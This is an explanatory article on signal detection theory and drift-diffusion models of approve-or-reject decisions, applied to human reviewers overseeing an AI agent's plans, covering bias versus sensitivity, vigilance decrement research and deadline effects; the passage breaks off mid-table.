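# Speed, Accuracy and Bias in Approve-or-Reject Decisions

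## What are the parts of an approve-or-reject decision?

In an approve-or-reject decision, a reviewer looks at one item and either lets it through or sends it back, without knowing for certain whether it is good. Editors, customs officers and pathologists have long made such decisions. People who supervise AI systems now make many of them, and a common worry is that they just approve when they are in a hurry. Psychologists have two well-developed models of these decisions. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell bad items from good ones and how readily the reviewer rejects. The drift-diffusion model adds the time the decision takes.

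Take an engineer whose company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent has written a plan for moving customer records to a new database, and it will start work once she approves. If one of the steps would delete the old records before anybody has checked the copy, she ought to reject the plan. If nothing of that sort is in it, she ought to approve. She has the text of the plan, a few minutes, and a rough sense of how often the agent gets such things wrong. Her decision can end in four ways:

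| | The plan is flawed | The plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **She rejects** | Catch (a "hit") | False rejection (a "false alarm") |
| **She approves** | Miss | Correct approval (a "correct rejection") |

The names in brackets are psychologists' terms. The last one, "correct rejection", is easy to misread because it means that the observer rightly reported no signal, which for the engineer means approving.

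The two kinds of error are seldom equally serious. In pill dispensing, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss may let a dispensing error through, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*.

Two rates describe all four outcomes. The catch rate is the share of flawed plans that she rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound plans that she rejects. The remaining flawed plans are her misses, and the remaining sound plans are her correct approvals. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates because it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all plans that are flawed. If one plan in twenty is flawed, an engineer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time.

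### Signal detection theory

The theory applies wherever people must judge on noisy evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a faint stimulus was present. As a simplification, the theory assumes that each plan leaves the engineer with an overall impression of how flawed it looks, and that a single number can express this impression. Flawed plans look worse on average, but a sound plan may contain an odd-looking step that turns out to be harmless, and a dangerous one may read smoothly. The impressions of sound plans and flawed plans therefore form two overlapping distributions. In the textbook version, both are bell-shaped (normal) and equally wide.

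Two quantities then determine how often she approves flawed plans and rejects sound ones. The first is her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", which is the distance between the centres of the two heaps in standard deviations. The second depends on her cutoff. She rejects every plan that looks worse than the cutoff and approves the rest. The criterion, written c, is the distance of that cutoff from the point midway between the heaps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes c more simply as the place where an overseer draws the line between flawed and sound work.

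Nobody can observe the impressions, but both quantities follow from the two rates:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and z(0.16) is roughly −1. Because of the minus sign in front of c, a higher c means more reluctance to reject.

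If the engineer has d' = 2 and c = 0.5, and the sound plans are centred at 0, then the flawed plans are centred at 2. Her cutoff is at 1.5, half a unit above the midpoint of 1. The average flawed plan lies half a standard deviation above the cutoff, so she rejects 69% of flawed plans. The average sound plan lies one and a half standard deviations below it, so she also rejects 6.7% of sound plans. The formulas recover d' and c from these two rates. Since z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.067) is −1.5, d' is their difference, 2, and c is minus half their sum, 0.5.

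If 100 of the next 1,000 plans she reviews are flawed, she will reject 69 of them and approve the other 31. She will also reject about 60 sound plans, so nearly half of her rejections will be mistakes. Someone reading her record might think she is too strict, even though she approved almost a third of the flawed plans.

She could do the same job with the same eyes and a different cutoff. With d' held at 2, the rates run like this:

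| Criterion c | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-rejection rate for every possible cutoff. A reviewer who changes only her criterion moves along one curve. To reach a curve that bows further toward the corner with all catches and no false rejections, she has to see the flaws more clearly. At d' = 0 the curve is a straight diagonal, because she rejects flawed and sound plans equally often at any cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed plan looks worse to her than a randomly chosen sound one. For d' = 2 it is 92%.

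The table also shows how accuracy misleads. On an even mix of flawed and sound plans, the engineer is right 84% of the time with c = 0 and only 74% of the time with c = −1. Anyone comparing those scores would conclude that the second engineer is less able, when she has exactly the same ability and a greater appetite for rejecting. (Which criterion is best depends on base rates and costs.)

Chen and colleagues measured such a case, though their reviewers were language models, not people. Five models each judged an assistant's recommendations on 19 tasks. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest price. The sound version recommends a restaurant in the second of four price tiers. The flawed version recommends one in the third, and the reviewer can read a customer's complaint about an $80 meal there. The researchers kept the recommendation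 and the wording of the evidence the same, but varied how elaborate an account of the assistant's checking came with the recommendation. Separately, they varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described, and including the names made false rejections much rarer. The pooled catch rate rose only from 99.3% with no account to 100% with a detailed one, while false rejections in the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. This is a large shift toward rejection, but it is weaker evidence that d' stayed the same, because a catch rate already near 100% could not rise much along with the false rejections.

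Such extreme rates also cause a practical problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to count 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5. Estimates of d' from small samples of flawed items are therefore unreliable, and companies rarely have large samples. The assumption that the heaps are equally wide can also fail. If flawed plans vary more in appearance than sound ones, the simple formula gives a different d' at different cutoffs, so a change in criterion alone can look like a change in ability.

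### The drift-diffusion model

Signal detection theory treats the impression as if it arrived all at once. A real engineer reads the first step and finds nothing wrong, frowns at the second, then finds an explanation in the third. The drift-diffusion model treats the decision as a running tally of such evidence. On a graph with time running from left to right, the tally starts between an upper line marked "reject" and a lower line marked "approve". Each moment brings a small piece of evidence that moves the tally up or down, so it follows a jagged path until it reaches one of the lines. The line it reaches is the decision, and the distance it has moved to the right is the time the decision took.

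The average slope of the pen's path is the drift rate. A plan that openly deletes a table with no backup gives a steep slope toward "reject", while a subtle flaw gives a nearly level one. Krajbich (2026) points out in *The Drift Diffusion Model* that the drift rate reflects the decision-maker's ability as well as the difficulty of the item. The jaggedness of the path is noise, which is why the same engineer might approve a plan on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. Over a brief interval dt, the tally x changes by dx = v dt + s dW, where v is the drift rate, s is the size of the noise, and dW is a random nudge that averages zero.

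The two lines are the decision thresholds. The wider apart they are, the more evidence the engineer gathers before committing. The starting point can be closer to one threshold than the other. If she expects the agent's plans to be fine, she may start nearer "approve" and then need less evidence to approve than to reject. Krajbich gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which the starting point is the decision-maker's prior belief. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* splits response time into encoding the stimulus, deciding, and carrying out the response. Encoding the stimulus and carrying out the response make up the non-decision time, which is not spent weighing evidence.

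The diffusion model is mostly useful here because it makes use of response times. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate the process with a walk in discrete steps. The thresholds lie at 0 and 20, the walk starts at 10, and each step has a 55% chance of going the right way. By the standard arithmetic for such walks, a reviewer who decides this way is correct 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. Suppose a second reviewer has clearer evidence, so that 60% of steps go the right way, but her thresholds are only 10 apart and she starts halfway between them. She is also correct 88% of the time, but takes only 19 steps on average. The two have practically the same d', about 2.4, and both have c = 0, so error counts cannot separate them. Their response times show that the first reviewer has weaker evidence and gathers it for longer before deciding. A manager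 would want to treat the two cases differently.

So d' corresponds only loosely to the drift rate. A steeper drift raises it, but so does a wider gap between the thresholds.

The criterion has two rough counterparts. One is the starting point. If the first reviewer's starting point moves from 10 to 5, nearer "approve", her catches fall from 88% to about 65% and her false rejections fall from 12% to 3%. In signal detection terms, c rises from 0 to about 0.7, while d' falls only from 2.4 to 2.2. The other counterpart is how she interprets each piece of evidence. She might count an unexplained step as mildly reassuring when a stricter colleague would count it as mildly worrying. Ratcliff and McKoon describe this as shifting the zero point of the drift rate, and they treat it as the exact analogue of moving the criterion. The two kinds of bias can produce similar errors but affect response times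 differently. A shifted starting point substantially changes both the quickest and the slowest responses, whereas a shifted zero point mainly changes the slowest.

The drift-diffusion model has a serious limit when applied to the engineer and her plan. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to decisions made in a single stage, with average response times under about 1 to 1.5 seconds. In *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) think that people probably make several attempts at the decision when response times are much longer. Even fairly simple judgments with AI help take much longer than 1.5 seconds. When Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, the average decision took 29 seconds in the fastest condition and 48.5 in the slowest. For a plan that takes minutes to read, the model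 is a good way to distinguish the possible causes of a fast approval, but numbers fitted from it would be much less trustworthy.

Even in the kind of task the model was designed for, its parts are hard to separate. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, explain that in principle clearer items should change only the drift rate, instructions to hurry only the thresholds, and expectations or payoffs only the starting point. They discuss a blinded test in which 17 research teams received 14 pairs of data sets and had to work out which of these differed within each pair. The teams did rather well at spotting the true differences, but many also reported changes in non-decision time that the experimenters had not intended. In several other studies, telling people to hurry lowered the estimated drift rate, as if the evidence itself had become worse. Smith and Lilburn attribute part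 of the problem to the task in the blinded test, which asks people to judge the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots and may give them evidence gradually instead of all at once. The experimenters thought that hurrying might really alter non-decision time. Either way, if the estimated drift rate falls when people are told to hurry, that does not by itself prove that they saw less.

### From radar to AI oversight

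Both models are much older than the problem of supervising AI. In 1860 Gustav Fechner was already treating errors of perception as the result of random noise. The ROC is named after the radar receivers of the Second World War, and in the early 1950s statisticians and psychologists turned the radar engineers' methods into a theory of human observers. The drift-diffusion model descends from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each observation, the tester calculates a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data so far than its rival does, and stops as soon as the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. Psychologists applied this idea to human choices, but when the start was midway between the thresholds, their model predicted that errors would take exactly as long as correct answers, which almost never happens. In 1978 Roger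 Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from one trial to the next, and the model could then produce the slow errors that experimenters kept finding.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose describing human oversight of AI in these terms in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and guidelines call for "effective" oversight of high-risk systems, which they argue is possible only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They use signal detection theory to separate two properties of an overseer: sensitivity, which is how well the person detects errors, and response bias, which is the person's tendency to report an error at a given level of apparent evidence. They also give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either.

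This is a framework, not a finding, and it is hardest to apply to unfairness. Every formula above requires someone to have already sorted the items into flawed and sound. That may be easy for a wrong diagnosis. For an unfair loan refusal, it depends on the standard of fairness, and Langer and colleagues accept that the analyst has to choose one. If the standard changes, the same overseer making the same decisions gets a different d'. The engineer's plans have the same problem, because experienced colleagues can disagree about whether a risky migration was flawed or merely bold.

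A larger group that includes Langer and Baum has since built the idea into a general account of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather evidence from cues until it warrants stepping in. This is close to the drift-diffusion model, though the paper does not use it. The paper lists too little time to look at a cue among the factors that impede detection. It lists people's prior beliefs and how serious they think errors would be among the factors that shape how they interpret a cue once they have noticed it. Too little time would mostly lower d', while the factors that shape interpretation would mostly move c, so a hurried overseer could go wrong in either way.

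### Which response counts as the signal

Researchers who apply the theory to AI do not agree on what the "signal" is, so a reader can take a result to mean its opposite. For Langer and colleagues, the signal is an error that people should detect. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, cite them as the model for their own analysis, but count a hit when a person follows correct advice from an AI. Benk and Miller score whether people spot a theme in a set of words, so a hit concerns the words, not the AI. These differences make the word "liberal", the usual label for a low or negative c, easy to misread, because its meaning depends on what the signal is.

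| Work | What counts as the signal | A "liberal" or negative criterion means being readier to |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | a flawed recommendation | reject |
| *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* | an error | flag an error |
| Berger and colleagues | correct AI advice | accept the advice |
| Benk and Miller | a theme that really is present | say that the theme is there |

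From here on, "signal" means a flaw, "catch" means rejecting a flawed item, and a higher c means more reluctance to reject.

Under the opposite convention, approving a sound item counts as the hit, so the hit rate is 1 minus the false-rejection rate and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the catch rate. Switching conventions leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c without changing its size. For example, Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets and examined cases where a person's first judgment differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.4 and, on the paper's own convention, a c of about +0.6, which makes these people "conservative" about taking advice. With the flaw as the signal, the same people catch 80% of the bad advice, reject 66% of the good advice, and have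 a c of about −0.6.

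## How can reluctance to reject be told apart from failure to see flaws?

The engineer with d' = 2 and c = 0.5 misses 31% of flawed plans. Suppose that six months later she misses half of them. We can't tell why from the miss rate alone. She may have become more reluctant to reject, so that a plan has to look worse before she sends it back, or she may have become worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones, perhaps because the agent's plans have grown longer and more complex.

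If only her criterion changed, it rose from 0.5 to 1. Sound plans still average 0 on her scale of impressions and flawed plans still average 2, but her cutoff has risen from 1.5 to 2. She rejects the plans that look worse than the cutoff, which are 50% of flawed plans and 2.3% of sound ones. If only her sensitivity changed, d' fell from 2 to 1. Flawed plans now average 1, so the midpoint is 0.5, and her unchanged criterion of 0.5 puts the cutoff at 1. She again catches 50% of flawed plans, but she rejects 15.9% of sound ones.

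Over 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed, her record would look like this:

| | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (d' = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 6.7% | 87% | 91% |
| More reluctant to reject (d' = 2, c = 1) | 50% | 2.3% | 93% | 93% |
| Sees flaws less clearly (d' = 1, c = 0.5) | 50% | 15.9% | 81% | 81% |

A manager who thinks she has become too lenient will ask her to be stricter. That works if her criterion moved, because going back to c = 0.5 restores her old record. If her sensitivity fell, she can still get back to 69% catches by being stricter, but she will then reject 31% of sound plans, or about 278 of the 900 instead of 60. What she needs is clearer evidence, such as a better summary of what each step deletes, or more time. (A reviewer who commits on less evidence also has a lower measured d'.)

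Offsetting reluctance with clearer evidence takes a large improvement in the evidence, though. With her criterion still at 1, she would need a d' of 3 to catch 69% again. Feedback might be an easier remedy. Rahnev Lab's *Publications*, a Georgia Tech psychology laboratory's list, includes a 2022 experiment on perceptual decisions by Haddara and Rahnev, whose title describes a "reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity" from feedback.

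### What has to be measured

Simpler figures are not enough to tell reluctance to reject from failure to see flaws. The miss rate in the table is 50% in both cases. The approval rate rises in one case and falls in the other, but it also depends on how many plans are flawed. If the agent improved until only about 6 plans in 1,000 were flawed, the approval rate would rise to 93% with no change in the engineer. And if she became both more reluctant to reject and less able to see flaws (d' = 1, c = 0.78), her approval rate would stay at 87% while the share of flawed plans she caught fell to 39%.

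Accuracy is misleading here too, because it rises to 93% when she becomes more reluctant to reject. An engineer who had become better at spotting flaws, with d' = 2.3 and c still at 0.5, would also be 93% accurate, and would catch 74% of flawed plans.

So the company needs her decisions on plans it knows are flawed and on plans it knows are sound. Someone has to check a sample of the plans independently, including some she approved. If the company rechecks only her rejections, it will find the sound plans she rejected but not the flawed ones she approved. Planting flawed plans is quicker, but planting many can shift the criterion the company wants to measure. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the share of trials with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. Detections and false alarms both rose with that share.

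A test with few plans measures d' imprecisely. With 25 flawed and 25 sound plans, a d' near 2 has a standard error of roughly 0.47. If the engineer's d' fell from 2 to 1 between two such tests, the fall would be only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, too little to rule out chance. With 100 plans of each kind in both tests, it would be more than 3 times the standard error. If 10% of ordinary plans are flawed, it takes about 1,000 of them to collect 100 flawed ones.

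The correction for rates of 0 or 1 only supplies a plausible number where the data give none. Suppose the engineer catches half of the flawed plans and rejects no sound ones. If she saw 20 sound plans, the usual correction treats her false-rejection rate as half a plan in 20, or 2.5%, and her d' is 1.96. If she saw 200, the rate becomes 0.25% and d' becomes 2.81. The difference between the two d' values comes entirely from the number of sound plans she saw, so it isn't evidence of a difference in her ability to see flaws.

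### Unequal spreads and confidence ratings

Even with plenty of plans, unequal spreads can still distort d'. Flawed plans could easily vary more than sound ones, since one might delete everything and another might contain a single wrong date. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for flawed plans and 1 for sound ones, the formula gives a d' of 1.83 at a cutoff of 1.5 and 2.17 at a cutoff of 2.5.

Confidence ratings can reveal the difference. The reviewer picks one of four answers: surely reject, probably reject, probably approve or surely approve. An analyst can then put the line between rejection and approval in three places and calculate sensitivity (d') at each.

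| Answers counted as rejections | d' if the spreads are equal | d' if flawed plans vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Surely reject | 2.0 (31% catches, 0.6% false rejections) | 2.2 (37%, 0.6%) |
| Surely or probably reject | 2.0 (69%, 6.7%) | 1.8 (63%, 6.7%) |
| Everything except surely approve | 2.0 (93%, 31%) | 1.5 (84%, 31%) |

If d' is the same in every row, the simple formula is safe. If d' varies, as it does in the last column, the analyst can estimate the two spreads separately or use the area under the ROC curve instead of d'. An easy way to check is to plot z(catch rate) against z(false-rejection rate). The points lie on a straight line whose slope is the spread of sound plans divided by the spread of flawed ones. The slope here is 0.67, whereas it would be 1 if the spreads were equal.

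The ratings can also show more directly whether she notices flaws. If she approves flawed plans hesitantly and sound plans confidently, she is still picking up signs of the flaws but not acting on them. Klein and Feltmate warn that asking for a rating after every response gives researchers better measurements but makes the task less like the real situations that prompted the research.

### A moved criterion at the same accuracy

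Benk and Miller used d' and c to compare ways of presenting help from an AI. They recruited 320 people in the UK through the online panel Prolific and kept 290. Each person looked for themes in sets of words, in ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without. The researchers had GPT-4 produce the AI's outputs beforehand and calibrated them to be right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs.

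| Design | Help given | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | – |
| Recommendation | A yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | The same, with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | The same recommendation, with a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | Evidence and uncertainty to explore, but no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

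All three designs with a recommendation lowered the criterion, while accuracy and d' did not differ reliably between the designs. The signal was a theme that was present, so a lower criterion means that people accepted a theme on less evidence. If we treat the proposed theme as the item under review and an impostor theme as the flaw, the same shift is a higher criterion for reporting a flaw, so recommendations made people more reluctant to reject. However, people were judging the themes rather than the AI's recommendations. When the AI wrongly said that a theme was absent, anyone who followed it rejected a theme that was present. The criterion therefore does not measure how often people caught the AI's errors.

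Sensitivity (d') "did not differ reliably", but a real difference is still possible. The standard error of each shift in the criterion (c) was 0.06. Sampling error in d' is about twice as large, or roughly 0.12 here, because d' is the difference between two z-scores and c is half their sum. Benk and Miller could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 in d', which is about as large as the shifts they found in c. Sensitivity rose between training and test in every design, most of all with exploration only. Over the same interval, the criterion fell for people who got a recommendation alone or with an explanation.

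Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d' but not c. Their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of such puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professional reviewers, and they call for studies of experts.

The experiment cannot show whether deciding faster shifted anyone's criterion, because nobody was hurried. Decisions averaged 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with exploration only, but this difference resulted from the design, which gave the exploration group more material to work through.

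### The dispute over long watches

In vigilance tasks, a person watches for rare targets over a long period. Norman Mackworth found in 1948 that people detect fewer targets as the watch goes on, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about whether people miss targets because they are reluctant to report them or because they have become less sensitive to them. The same question arises when a reviewer catches fewer flaws as a long coding session goes on. The target is the signal, so failing to report one corresponds to approving a flawed plan, and a higher c again means more reluctance to act.

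According to Klein and Feltmate's history, researchers disagreed almost as soon as they applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers became more reluctant to report targets, while J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that d' fell. However, detections did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, in which the targets were slightly brighter flashes and watchers chose "sure" or "not sure" after each answer. They again found no fall in d'.

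Parasuraman seemed to have reconciled the two sides in 1979. In his experiment with sounds, detections and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d') fell in only one. In that condition, tones came 30 times a minute, and listeners had to compare each tone with one they remembered to notice a slight increase in loudness. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then suggested that sensitivity loss was much more common. It found an average effect size of 0.71 across 138 conditions from 42 studies, which covered many kinds of task.

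Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed that conclusion in 2016, arguing that modern vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to tell the two causes apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain why in *Beyond detection rate*. Lost sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, whereas growing reluctance lowers both. If false alarms start at zero, they cannot fall, so growing reluctance looks like lost sensitivity.

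The distortion can be large. If a watcher with d' = 3 raises her criterion, c, from 0.5 to 1, her detection rate falls from 84% to 69% and her false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.6%. With 40 non-targets per period, about three in ten such watchers will make no false alarms in either period. The usual correction then sets both false-alarm rates at 1.25%. With detection rates of 84% and 69%, d' appears to fall from 3.2 to 2.7, although it has not changed, and c appears to rise by only 0.25 instead of 0.5.

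To get more false alarms, Thomson and colleagues asked people online to respond to words for four-legged animals. For some people, the other words all named everyday objects. Others also saw lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted all the responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more reluctant to respond. When they compared targets with lures alone, only the increased reluctance remained.

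Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, defended the older view. They pointed out that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion too, and the example above supports this. They also objected that adding lures creates three kinds of item instead of two, with more than one possible cutoff and three different sensitivities, so comparing targets with lures is no longer the simple case the theory describes. Finally, they had doubts about a 12-minute task that people could do anywhere and with anyone around.

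That last objection is now much weaker. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Hancock and Szalma (2019), who had both signed the rebuttal, gave the same task to 130 people in a laboratory. They replicated the results of Thomson and colleagues when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The objection about three kinds of item still applies, because they used the same words.

Neither side denies that watchers become more reluctant to report targets. Fraulini and colleagues accept this as well established, but argue that sensitivity falls too. One explanation for the reluctance is that people begin by expecting too many targets and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate report that Craig found strong support for this explanation in an analysis of 30 published studies.

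### Approving without reading

Watchers may also stop looking. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett already stressed the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. The engineer, in this case, would approve some plans unread. Suppose she approves 28% of plans without reading them and reviews the rest as she used to, with d' = 2 and c = 0.5. She will catch 50% of flawed plans and reject 4.8% of sound ones. The formulas turn those rates into d' = 1.66 and c = 0.83, as if she had become both less perceptive and more reluctant to reject, even though her d' and c are unchanged for the plans she reads.

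Showing the person more plans of the same kind will not separate reluctance to reject from failure to see flaws. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two numbers, a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, cannot determine four unknowns: sensitivity, the cutoff, how often attention lapses, and how often the person guesses "yes" during a lapse.

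Researchers can separate these causes by varying the signal's strength and plotting the share of "yes" responses against it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A change in the cutoff shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not looking will miss even the most obvious signal. The engineer's company could plant flaws ranging from subtle to glaring. If she catches only 72% of the glaring ones, she is probably approving about 28% of plans unread. Asking her to be stricter about the plans she reads will not help with those.

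Gyles and colleagues applied a related model to a task that is closer to review work than watching for flashes is. People saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and judged whether they came from a source with higher or lower values on average. Signals appeared on 20% of trials. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more frequent and people guessed "yes" less often during them, but their judgments became less noisy. These changes had modest effects on people's answers, and the effects partly cancelled out.

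The largest of these experiments, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found no loss of sensitivity, even though its designers had chosen conditions to encourage one. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small probes in visual noise 40 times a minute. They became more reluctant to report a target, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but model comparisons gave decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani reported a real loss of sensitivity from similar curves in 2021, so the method does not rule one out in advance.

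Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) dealt with lapses more simply in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, by asking for an answer on every trial. People watched a stream of images and judged whether each one stayed on the screen for a short time (1.64 seconds) or a long time (2.04 seconds). Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion (c) rose, while sensitivity (d') showed no reliable change. Missed answers also became more frequent over time, but they did not cause the criterion shift.

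The recent evidence therefore favours reluctance and lapses over lost sensitivity, at least in short tasks, but it does not show that sensitivity never falls. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but they say it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss altogether. They want researchers to return to the older question of which tasks cause it, using methods that avoid this artefact.

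### What response times can add

Some psychologists have proposed that response times, analyzed with the drift-diffusion model, can also show where a bias comes from. In their view, a biased drift rate means that the item itself looks different to the person, while a shifted starting point means that the person decides differently about an item that looks the same. If they are right, the engineer's response times could show whether her trust in the agent changes how its plans look to her or only how much evidence she wants before rejecting one.

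Chen and Rahnev tested this on 85 people in three experiments, reported in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*. On each of 768 trials, a participant saw a whole number and judged which of two sources had produced it. One source averaged 120 and the other 140, both with a standard deviation of 20. The number was easy to read and there was no time limit, so any bias had to come from participants' judgment, not from what they saw. Before each number, a cue might indicate that one source was three times as likely, or that correctly choosing one source would earn more.

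In the experiment that used only cues about likelihood, people chose the higher source 76% of the time when the cue favoured it and 26% of the time when the cue favoured the other. The fitted starting point moved from −0.65 to 0.64 between the two cues, as the proposal predicts. But the bias in drift rate also moved, from −0.29 to 0.32, and cues about reward shifted both parameters as well. A bias in drift rate therefore doesn't prove that anything looked different to people.

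Another proposal is to use confidence ratings to tell a perceptual effect from a decision bias, because only a perceptual effect should move the point at which people feel least sure. This did not work in the first experiment. That point was 144 when the cue favoured the lower source and 109 when it favoured the higher one, although the numbers on the screen looked the same.

Chen and Rahnev let only the starting point and the bias in drift rate vary with the cue, and kept the drift rate itself fixed. Their result is about telling two kinds of bias apart, and doesn't show how well a fitted drift rate measures sensitivity. They also discuss a 2022 study by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, in which people compared line lengths. Perceptual manipulations biased the drift rate more than cognitive ones did, and the relative size of the two effects may still be informative. But if the engineer's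 response times showed a drift toward "approve", that would not by itself mean that the flaws had become harder for her to see, because she might simply expect the agent to be right.

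## How does a deadline change the decision?

A deadline can make a reviewer measurably worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones even if the evidence in front of her is as good as before. The simplest version of the drift-diffusion model shows why. The "reject" threshold lies at +A, the "approve" threshold lies at −A, and the tally starts at 0, so the engineer leans neither way. When the plan is flawed, the tally drifts upward at an average rate v. When it is sound, the tally drifts downward at the same rate. The noise has size s. In 2006, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, set out the formulas for this case:

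error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) × tanh(Av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so with high thresholds the decision takes about A/v seconds, the time the tally would take to reach a threshold without noise. Non-decision time is added to this.

Let v be 0.5 per second and s be 1. (A real plan takes minutes to read, but seconds keep the numbers small.)

| Threshold A | Error rate | Mean decision time | Measured d' |
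|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 5.4 s | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.0 s | 2.4 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.9 s | 1.2 |

The plans and the engineer's ability to read them are the same in every row. The only difference is that she stops sooner, which lowers her d' from 3.3 to 1.2. Her criterion stays at 0 because both kinds of error increase equally.

When most plans are sound, lower thresholds also reduce the share of plans approved. If 10% of plans are flawed, the engineer approves 86% of all plans when A is 3 but only 68% when A is 1. With the lower thresholds she approves more flawed plans, but she wrongly rejects a larger number of sound ones because there are many more of them. Haste increases approvals only if something else favours approval, such as a starting point nearer the approval threshold.

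### When to stop gathering evidence

Someone who can always look longer has to decide when to stop. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* calls this a "stopping problem" and describes Wald's sequential probability ratio test as the first attempt to solve it.

Suppose that each clue in a plan points toward a flaw 60% of the time if the plan is flawed and 40% of the time if it is sound. A clue that points toward a flaw then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 60/40, or 1.5, and a clue that points the other way divides them by 1.5. If half of all plans are flawed, the odds start at 1 to 1. The engineer stops as soon as one side is five clues ahead. The odds in favor of that side are then 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so she is right 88% of the time. She needs 19 clues on average. If she had to fix the number of clues in advance, she would need about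 35 to be right as often. She saves time because she can stop early when the clues agree.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Bogacz and colleagues show that this test becomes the drift-diffusion model as the clues become smaller and more frequent, so the model with fixed thresholds is, on average, the fastest way to reach a given accuracy. This holds only if every plan offers equally strong evidence and nothing cuts the decision short. Even then, an individual decision can run very long.

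How accurate the engineer should be depends on how bad an error is compared with lost time, and the test does not settle that. Suppose she counts each error as a fixed amount of lost time and wants to minimize the total, including the time she spends deciding. With the formulas above, a threshold of 1 is best if an error is as bad as losing 9 seconds, and a threshold of 3 is best if it is as bad as losing 52 seconds. If an error is as bad as losing an hour, the best threshold is about 7.5, at which she takes 15 seconds on average and makes fewer than one error in a thousand decisions. Errors are about 70 times as bad in this case as in the 52-second case, but they justify less than three times as much deliberation.

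Psychologists often use a different goal, the reward rate, which Princeton University course slides define as the share of correct answers divided by the total time per decision, including the delay before the next one. A threshold of 1 gives the most correct answers per minute if 5.4 seconds pass between decisions, but the best threshold rises to 3 if 44 seconds pass. A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to hurry even without a deadline, because every extra second on one plan delays the next. However, the reward rate counts an error only as a missed reward, so it would be a poor goal for someone whose mistakes can delete customer records.

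### Three kinds of time pressure

"Time pressure" can mean several things, and they change the decision in different ways.

| Pressure | Example | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
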